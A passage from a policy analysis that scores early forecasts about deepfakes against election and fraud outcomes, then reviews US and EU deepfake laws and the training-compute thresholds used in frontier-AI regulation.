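By the same reasoning, he worried about rich and skilled forgers. Detection programs did badly on fakes from generators they had not been trained on. A state could build its own generator, collect its own recordings of the target, and publish nothing until a crucial moment. In a second paper that year, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hwang concluded that crude deepfakes could be "kept largely at bay" and that tailored ones would be the greater threat over time. He also saw limits on skilled forgers, who have to find enough data, train a model in time and avoid being identified. Like Clark, he wanted better tracking of progress in generative models, through common reporting standards for researchers.

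Hwang expected ordinary editing to remain competitive with deepfakes. Making the best deepfakes had taken experts and up to eight processors costing thousands of dollars each, while a false caption costs nothing. People call such simple fakes *cheapfakes*. For example, a widely shared photograph of a Somali woman was said to show the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, but it was taken in 1978, four years before Omar was born. In ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, Hwang added that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts, already achieved a lot with cheap labour and probably had little to gain from AI.

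Even so, he was surprised that propagandists had not used deepfakes more, and he thought they would as the tools became cheaper. An article he wrote with Clint Watts in 2020 was headlined "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy".

### Disagreement about fraud

Most forecasters concentrated on politics, but *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) examined crime. In February 2020 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought together more than thirty people from finance, technology and regulation, and they disagreed sharply. Some ranked deepfakes among the most serious technological threats and predicted that they would undermine trust across the financial system. Others thought that banks' existing checks could easily adapt. They had only a handful of documented cases to argue from. In the best known, criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief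 executive and persuaded his British subordinate to transfer $243,000.

Bateman therefore worked through ten scenarios, comparing each with what criminals already did. He distinguished *broadcast* fakes, published for a mass audience, from *narrowcast* fakes, sent privately to one person or a few. Journalists and platforms can check a public video, but hardly anyone monitors a phone call. He thought cloned voices could help with identity theft, scams in which the caller poses as a relative, and fraudulent payments, and that faked live video calls would be a more ambitious next step. He did not expect crime to change wholesale, because impersonating a particular relative takes more research and effort than sending mass emails. He also saw no serious threat to the stability of healthy economies.

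### The forecasts scored

| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crootof: a deepfake disrupts a campaign by the end of 2018 | Use and effect | Wrong |
| Clark: fakes become easier to make and more convincing | Capability and access | Right |
| Hwang: fakes from popular tools become easier to detect | Capability | Partly right in the laboratory |
| Hwang: detection keeps crude deepfakes largely at bay | Use | Mostly wrong |
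| Hwang: skilled forgers' tailored fakes become the greater threat | Use and effect | No good evidence so far |
| Hwang: crude edits remain competitive | Use | Right, at least up to 2024 |
| Bateman: deepfakes strengthen fraud aimed at particular people | Use and effect | Right |

**Capability and access.** Clark's forecast was fairly safe because it predicted improvement without giving a date or level, so it could fail only if progress stopped. But the tools did spread very widely. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites a *Financial Times* investigation that linked a rise in fake political audio to cheap voice-cloning services from companies such as ElevenLabs. In 2025 OpenAI launched its video generator Sora without basic guardrails against impersonation, according to Indicator. Hwang had expected a shortage of recordings to protect people who were not famous, but that protection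 was already weakening when he wrote. Bateman reported that a single photograph was enough to make a moving deepfake, and that five minutes of speech was enough to make a convincing voice.

**Detection.** Hwang's reasoning about detection holds up in part, as the retrained detector in the DF26 tests showed. It failed at the last step, where someone must run the detector and act on the result. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found that fakes in the 2024 elections were overwhelmingly exposed by journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, not by detection software.

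The evidence from Canada's federal election of April 2025 is similar. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to find AI-made images in 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Six months later, 13.8% of the X posts with AI-made images had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of other X posts with images. These figures give no sign that X was looking for fakes to remove, although many of the AI images were harmless and X had little reason to remove those.

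### Who used deepfakes, and how

In 2019 Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that researchers working on detection were "outgunned". By October 2020 the feared videos had not appeared. Farid explained their absence in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) by comparing a deepfake to a bazooka and simple video editing to a slingshot, and said "the slingshot works". *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* suggests that platforms' efforts, new laws, public awareness and the difficulty of getting the tools all helped to prevent harm. If so, the warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. By 2024 the difficulty of getting the tools had largely disappeared.

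Deepfakes appeared in the elections of 2024, but crude edits, known as cheapfakes, still outnumbered them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a forger could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-made content in the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

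The best-known American case was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the message was a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made. Their cost estimates are persuasive for single recordings like this one, but would be less so for a forger who wanted hundreds of different recordings or did not want an actor to know about the plan. A database of known cases will also miss fakes that circulated only in private messages or that nobody recognised as fake.

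That last gap matters for Hwang's forecast about skilled forgers, because the best tailored fake would not appear in any database. Still, most fakes in the public record were made with cheap commercial products. Hwang had assumed that forgers would need their own generator to get past the platforms' detectors. Because platforms did not reliably stop fakes made with ordinary tools, forgers had little reason to build anything better.

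Rich organisations did use deepfakes in the 2026 American midterm elections, but openly. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This implies that they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

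*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes several of these ads. In Pennsylvania, a synthetic version of Governor Josh Shapiro said that AI had made the ad he appeared in. A Michigan ad showed the Democratic Senate candidate playing an invented board game with a "Death to America" card, and disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud. Others, including a series that showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments, did not disclose that they used AI.

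These ads would have been hard to judge under the wager's terms, which assumed a hoax that works until somebody exposes it. An ad that is openly fake leaves nothing to expose. Hwang's papers were also mainly about forgers who work in secret. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote their own side, because secret attacks carry legal and reputational risks. That explains the Shapiro ad better than the Ossoff ads.

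### Effects on elections

Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding an election in 2024, among contests that included those in the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The strongest candidate for an exception is a fake audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, which came out in September 2023 during the quiet period before the vote, when the media may not report on the campaign. Hwang had feared that a skilled forger would use this kind of timing, but whether the recording changed the result is disputed.

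A lack of documented cases doesn't prove there was no effect, because a shift of a few thousand votes would be very hard to trace to one video. But there are two separate reasons to expect small effects. First, video adds less credibility than people assume. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with a professional actor and found that people believed them about as often as false claims in text or audio. Second, most fakes reach few people. In the Canadian study, AI-made images accounted for 7.9% of the image posts on X but only 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones for 0.1%. However, Livernoche and colleagues found that realistic, news-like fabrications drew more views than most other political fakes, so the average understates the reach of the fakes most likely to mislead.

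Before 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that there would be no flood of effective AI misinformation, and events up to 2024 confirmed this. They argued that AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not the cost of distributing it. They add that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so more of them would persuade few people who disagree.

The midterms tested the two arguments separately, because this time the campaigns paid for distribution. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads still did not sway voters. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country, and he won. This favours the argument about belief only slightly, because a candidate can win despite ads that lost him votes, and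 Republicans lost so widely that it's hard to separate the effect of the ads from that of the party's other problems. An experiment that showed the ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others would give much better evidence.

Fakes may also do harm without deceiving anyone. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that he worries less about people falling for AI-made media than about dishonest people dismissing real recordings as deepfakes. Clark's example from Gabon had suggested this risk in 2019. Barari and his co-authors found some support for it in their experiment. People often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. None of the forecasts quantified this kind of doubt, and nobody has measured its effect on an election.

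### Effects on fraud

In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that a finance worker had sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of several company officials. Daukantas recounts the case in *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes*, and Raza identifies the company as the engineering firm Arup. Bateman had described this kind of live video fraud as the next step, and the loss was about a hundred times as large as in the German case. Raza also reports that complaints to the FBI mentioning synthetic media have grown more than tenfold, and that more of the reported incidents are cloned-voice calls to families than attacks on companies. The total losses are uncertain because the FBI often counts such cases as ordinary business fraud.

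The experts who expected deepfakes to become a serious tool for fraudsters were therefore right. Bateman's judgement that the financial system was safe has also held up so far, since the known victims are families and firms. A fraudster needs to fool only one victim, whereas a political fake has to survive public scrutiny and then change votes. Kapoor and Narayanan had set aside four financial scams in their database for much the same reason, noting that a more realistic video could make a scam more convincing.

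Researchers nevertheless kept preparing for the political threat. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, though the search probably missed some work from security conferences. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 dealt with faked video of public figures. Another 111 dealt with audio, nearly always prerecorded, and none focused mainly on live fakes.

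## What prompted the laws on deepfakes

Most early forecasts were about elections, but the laws that followed deal mainly with unwanted calls and fake nude images, which had already hurt people. Three of four major rules adopted since the start of 2024 followed documented harm, while the fourth, the labelling duty in the EU's AI Act, began as a precaution. None of the official texts refers to a test of how well people or programs detect fakes, although such tests existed.

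### AI voices in robocalls

From March 2023, newspapers reported on scammers who cloned a child's or grandchild's voice and phoned the family for money. On 16 November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls. On 16 January 2024 the attorneys general of 26 states urged the FCC to treat every AI-generated voice as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts automated calls. Within a week, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in President Biden's cloned voice.

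The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the rule about a week after that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), interpreted the proposal as a response to both the Biden call and the attorneys general. The commissioners adopted the rule on 2 February, and it took effect on 8 February. The Biden call probably sped up a decision the FCC was already close to making, since its November notice had said voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 Act.

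The text of the FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), relies on news reports for its evidence of harm. Rosenworcel wrote that voice-cloning tools had become more accessible, but gave no figures. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described the Biden call, fake kidnappings and "grandparent" scams, and expected more of them because they worked so well. He based this prediction on incidents, not on any trend in the technology.

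Under the ruling, anyone who makes a call with an AI-generated voice needs the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and for some exempt calls. The caller must also state who is responsible for the message and, when selling something, offer a way to refuse further calls. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking, so the rule applies however convincing the voice is. The 1991 Act also covers prerecorded voices, so hiring an impersonator to record the Biden message would not have avoided it. The FCC had already used the Act in 2023 to impose a $5.1 million fine on the organisers of a 2020 robocall campaign against voting.

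### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Sexual deepfakes were common long before political ones. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* reports that nonconsensual sexual material made up 96% of synthetic videos online in 2019. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), which argues for tougher laws, reports that by 2022 some websites let anyone make a deepfake for free in under 30 seconds. It also cites figures showing that sexual deepfakes increased by more than 400% between 2022 and 2023 and that 99% of their targets are women. Both of these figures come from a single commercial website, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of exact numbers.

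The best-known case behind the American law involved Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. In 2023 a classmate used an AI tool to make fake nude images of her and other girls, and her family spent months trying to get them taken down. Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, took up the case and sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Congress received the final bill on 16 January 2025 and passed it on 28 April with almost no opposition. President Trump signed it on 19 May.

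The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains no findings, the section in which American lawmakers often set out their evidence. Its full title does refer to "known exploitation", which suggests that Congress was responding to harm already under way. The Act has two main parts:

- It is now a crime to knowingly publish a real or fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it and the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For images of minors it is three years, and the prosecution must show an intent to abuse, humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually.
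- Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process. The Act does not regulate the tools that make the images. Latham & Watkins concluded in *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025) that the criminal penalties were aimed at the people who post the images.

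The criminal part includes a test of realism for fakes. A "digital forgery" must be, to a reasonable person, "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. That resembles a capability threshold, but courts apply it to individual images, not to the tools that make them. The test also fits the harm badly, because an image with an obvious flaw or a caption admitting that it is fake may fall outside the offence, although it can humiliate the person just as much.

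### Labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act was the least reactive of the four rules. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, included a duty to disclose deepfakes in its first draft in April 2021, before image generators were widely used. Negotiators later added a duty to mark AI output. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, EU lawmakers wrote that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from real content, and that the systems are widely available. They also cited fraud, impersonation and manipulation.

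That is the only argument from capability behind these four rules. It includes no number, and no particular score would have changed the duty. However, recitals seldom cite studies, so lawmakers may have read some even though none are cited here.

The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, must put a mark in the system's output that software can detect. Whoever uses a system to make a deepfake must tell viewers that the content is artificial. For an obviously satirical, artistic or fictional work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.

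These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies whose systems were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*), while members of the European Parliament preferred 2 November 2026 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

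### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not mention them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes an international outcry. In March the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions. They reached a deal on 7 May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) also links the deal to the outrage over Grok.

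The official reasons cite harm already done. The recitals refer to the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems and call the images sexual violence, particularly against women, but do not name Grok. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, said of the apps, "They impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and all AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies may not supply a system in either of two cases:

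1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case covers general-purpose products like Grok, whose makers intended them for other uses. Users break the law only if they set out to make the prohibited material, so someone who gets a nude image by accident does not. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for unmarked output.

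Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible in the EU after the ban began. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Those companies are easier to reach than an anonymous website abroad, but it is too early to judge the results of this more indirect approach.

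### How long the rules took

The intervals in the table start from two dates. "Easy to get" is the year by which people without special skills could use the tools. That year is 2022 for images, based on the evidence in *Combatting deepfakes*, and 2023 for voices, when the press reports cited by the FCC began. "Harm on record" is 2019 in every row, the year of both CSIS's figure for sexual videos and the fraud that used a clone of a German chief executive's voice. The intervals are approximate because they are differences between calendar years.

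| Rule | Easy to get | Harm on record | Rule applies | Years since easy to get | Years since harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 2023 | 2019 | 8 February 2024 | 1 | 5 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: crimes | 2022 | 2019 | 19 May 2025 | 3 | 6 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal by platforms | 2022 | 2019 | 19 May 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| AI Act, Article 50: labels, and marks on new systems' output | 2022 | 2019 | 2 August 2026 | 4 | 7 |
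| AI Act, Article 50: marks on older systems' output | 2022 | 2019 | 2 December 2026 | 4 | 7 |
| EU nudification ban | 2022 | 2019 | 2 December 2026 | 4 | 7 |

The response looks much faster when counted from the event that drew public attention. The FCC's ruling took effect less than three weeks after the Biden call, and the EU's ban about eleven months after the Grok scandal. The FCC could use a 1991 law and an inquiry it had already opened, and the EU was already negotiating a bill. Congress had to pass a new law, and did so well over a year after the Elliston Berry case.

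In every case in the table, people were harmed before the tools became easy to get. A threshold set at the point where anyone can make a convincing fake would therefore have been reached too late to help the first victims. A lower threshold, such as a hobbyist being able to put a woman's face into a pornographic video, would have given more warning, but someone would have had to choose it in advance.

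A missing forecast was not the main cause of the delay. Lawmakers did not need to predict what future generators would do, because the 2019 figure for sexual videos was already evidence of the harm, but they did not act on it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 16 months from the introduction of the final bill to the platforms' deadline. At that speed, a bill introduced in September 2020 could have put the removal duty in force by the start of 2022.

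### Rules without a performance level

All four rules regulate conduct or products rather than capability. The FCC regulates how people make calls, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers what people publish and what platforms host, and Article 50 covers how people present AI output. The nudification ban covers what a product does for its users, and the recitals state that it should not stop companies from developing the underlying ability to generate images.

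The ban's second case comes closest to requiring a test. Suppose a regulator asks an image generator for nude pictures of 1,000 consenting volunteers and gets three. The regulation does not specify whether three in 1,000 counts as "reproducible", or whether blocking the other 997 requests makes the safeguards adequate. The recitals advise comparing safeguards with the state of the art, so the standard will rise as filters improve. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Any numerical limit will apply to how often the safeguards fail, which a company can change without making its model less capable.

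There is a good case for making rules this way. A court that has the image and the person shown in it does not need to know what share of viewers could have spotted the fake. No one has to defend a detection score, which would depend on test conditions and soon go out of date. For sexual images, detection is the wrong thing to measure, because the victim suffers even when everyone knows the picture is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, made a similar point about labels when the nudification ban took effect, saying that being transparent about such content is "not nearly enough".

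Unlike realism scores, incidents also show which uses of deepfakes are spreading. CSIS argues that forgers adopt AI most where it gives them a large advantage over older methods, as it does in fraud more than in spreading false stories. The same generators serve both purposes, so their realism scores would not have predicted this difference. Rules that follow clear harm also meet little resistance. For example, nobody who commented on the FCC's inquiry opposed its conclusions.

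Waiting for an incident before making a rule leaves the first victims unprotected. A platform can take an image down within 48 hours, but it cannot delete the copies on classmates' phones or make the classmates forget what they saw. The timing of a rule also depends on which incidents get attention. Families had been losing money to scams using cloned voices for months before the FCC opened its inquiry, and the ruling came only after someone cloned the president's voice. Women had been the main targets of deepfakes since at least 2019, but sexual deepfakes became a federal crime only in 2025. If a first incident could kill thousands of people, as with an engineered virus, governments need to act before it happens.

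### Acting earlier in the supply chain

*Combatting deepfakes* proposes to prevent more of the harm by making companies liable before anyone publishes a fake. It describes a supply chain that starts with a few developers of powerful models, runs through the companies that offer those models or rent out computing power, and ends with billions of possible users. It argues that punishing only the users means chasing the largest and least visible group. Two witnesses at congressional hearings in 2023, the computer scientist David Doermann and Sam Gregory, who works on video evidence and human rights, also wanted technology companies to bear more responsibility.

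The proposal would require developers to remove illegal material from their training data, train models to refuse requests for sexual or fraudulent fakes, and show that users cannot easily bypass the refusals. Companies that offer models or computing power would have to watch for abuse and cut off abusers, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. A company that fails to take reasonable steps would be liable for negligence.

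The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes and requires social media companies to look for illegal content, but it puts no duties on model developers. A later British bill would have covered people who make tools intended to produce such images. *Combatting deepfakes* objects that a developer could simply deny the intention. The EU's ban largely avoids this problem because its second case depends on what a company should have foreseen.

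The proposal works best for services that run on a company's own computers, where the company can see what users ask for, block some requests and fix safeguards that fail. DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, runs on the user's own machine, so its makers cannot monitor or withdraw it, and checks by firms that rent out computing power do not help. The most convincing video generator in the DF26 tests is also free to download. New duties can prevent another service like Grok from producing images that undress people on request, but they do little about software already in circulation.

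Another difficulty is that the same abilities have legitimate uses. *Combatting deepfakes* compares its proposal to satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in missiles. Image generators have no equivalent limit, because the skill that produces a fake nude also produces anatomical illustrations and life drawings. The difference is whether the image shows a recognisable real person and whether that person has agreed. The EU's exceptions follow that distinction, protecting consensual images, medical uses, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate, and art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person. Testers may also generate child abuse material to check a system's safeguards, but only where national law gives them a defence.

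Rules on publication raise a different problem for free expression. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but one that wrongly leaves an image up may face action by the Federal Trade Commission. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, so the safe choice for them is to remove whatever anyone complains about. The exception for matters of public concern applies to the Act's crimes but not to the removal duty, and the person who posted the image has no procedure under the Act for contesting its removal. A politician could therefore use a complaint to suppress a genuine and newsworthy picture, at least temporarily.

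## Training-compute thresholds in American and European law

Laws on the most powerful general-purpose models set a numerical threshold, unlike the deepfake laws, which don't specify how good a fake has to be. But the number measures *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute is counted in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. American rules that count operations mostly use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

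Training compute is an even less direct measure of harm than a benchmark score, because it is a proxy for the score, which is itself a proxy for what the model can do. Legislators still chose it for practical reasons.

### Why legislators count operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying this definition requires working out which models qualify, preferably before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the Commission uses training compute for a lower threshold in the same law. General-purpose models have too many uses to make a list of abilities to check for feasible, and companies need a condition that is simple to check. Training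 compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" and may adopt other criteria later.

Thresholds based on training compute rely on a pattern that Whittlestone and Clark pointed to in 2021, that language models became more capable as more computing power went into them. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

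The usual estimate is:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

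The formula covers one pass through the training data, but the laws also count other computation. Recital 111 includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model. For models that use only part of their network for each token, *N* should be the number of parameters used per token, not the total.

### What each line sets off

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government how they trained the models, how they protected them from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a specialised biology model can be dangerous even if it is far smaller than a chatbot. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling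 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order can have covered very few released models, since three months after it was revoked analysts knew of only two above 10²⁶ operations.

The EU has two training-compute thresholds under the AI Act. Above the lower one, 10²³ operations, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model can exceed this threshold without being general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations.

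Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, but it can contest the classification. Under *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII include the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its benchmark results, though the annex sets no threshold score. They also include reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

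California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines compute with revenue. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. A well-funded developer with nothing on sale yet would be exempt from most of these duties, however capable its model.

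California legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a State Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. The law firm Orrick notes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could exceed the law's compute threshold as computing advances.

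**New York and Illinois.** Both states have passed laws modeled on California's, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 restores the audit requirement that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

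| Rule | Criterion | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations, plus the type of output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
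| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified test of cyber capability | Voluntary early access for the government |

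Crossing one of these thresholds mostly obliges a company to produce information, and none of them stops a company from training or releasing a model. A misplaced threshold therefore does much less harm than it would under a licensing system.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a set of recommendations for implementing SB 53 published in California in November 2026, would not change the state's compute threshold. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its title repeats the motto of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the law. The summary proposes no new compute figure and treats which companies to cover as a design choice still to be made. It asks California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

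### Two federal orders in 2026

The US government has moved from compute thresholds to testing capabilities directly. Under the order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies must build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

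The order of 29 September 2026, which announces an era of "Super Intelligence", sets no threshold for compute or capability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition, which could still include a compute or capability criterion.

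Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that a word that already covers every AI system can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. That would matter if legislators had planned to use the word as a threshold, but none of the rules in the table uses it that way.

### How many models will cross the lines

A regulator needs to know how many models it will have to supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a forecast to the end of 2028, published through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute known as GovAI. They worked in three stages:

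1. They projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.
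3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, using the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

The third stage also needs a guess about what share of the year's training compute goes to the largest model. That share had mostly been between 10% and 50%. Kumar and Manning allowed for lower values because they expected more companies to train at the largest scale. When the largest model takes a smaller share, the same total compute can train more models of nearly that size.

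| Line | Released models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

There is little to check the forecast against so far. If the counts grew at a constant percentage rate from April 2025 to the 2028 medians, there would have been about three models above 10²⁶ in October 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reported that month that outside analysts put the number at "only a few". That is consistent with the forecast, but also with much faster or slower growth. On the same path there would now be about 10 models above 10²⁶ and about 60 above 10²⁵. The list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish will provide a better check, because companies often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it.

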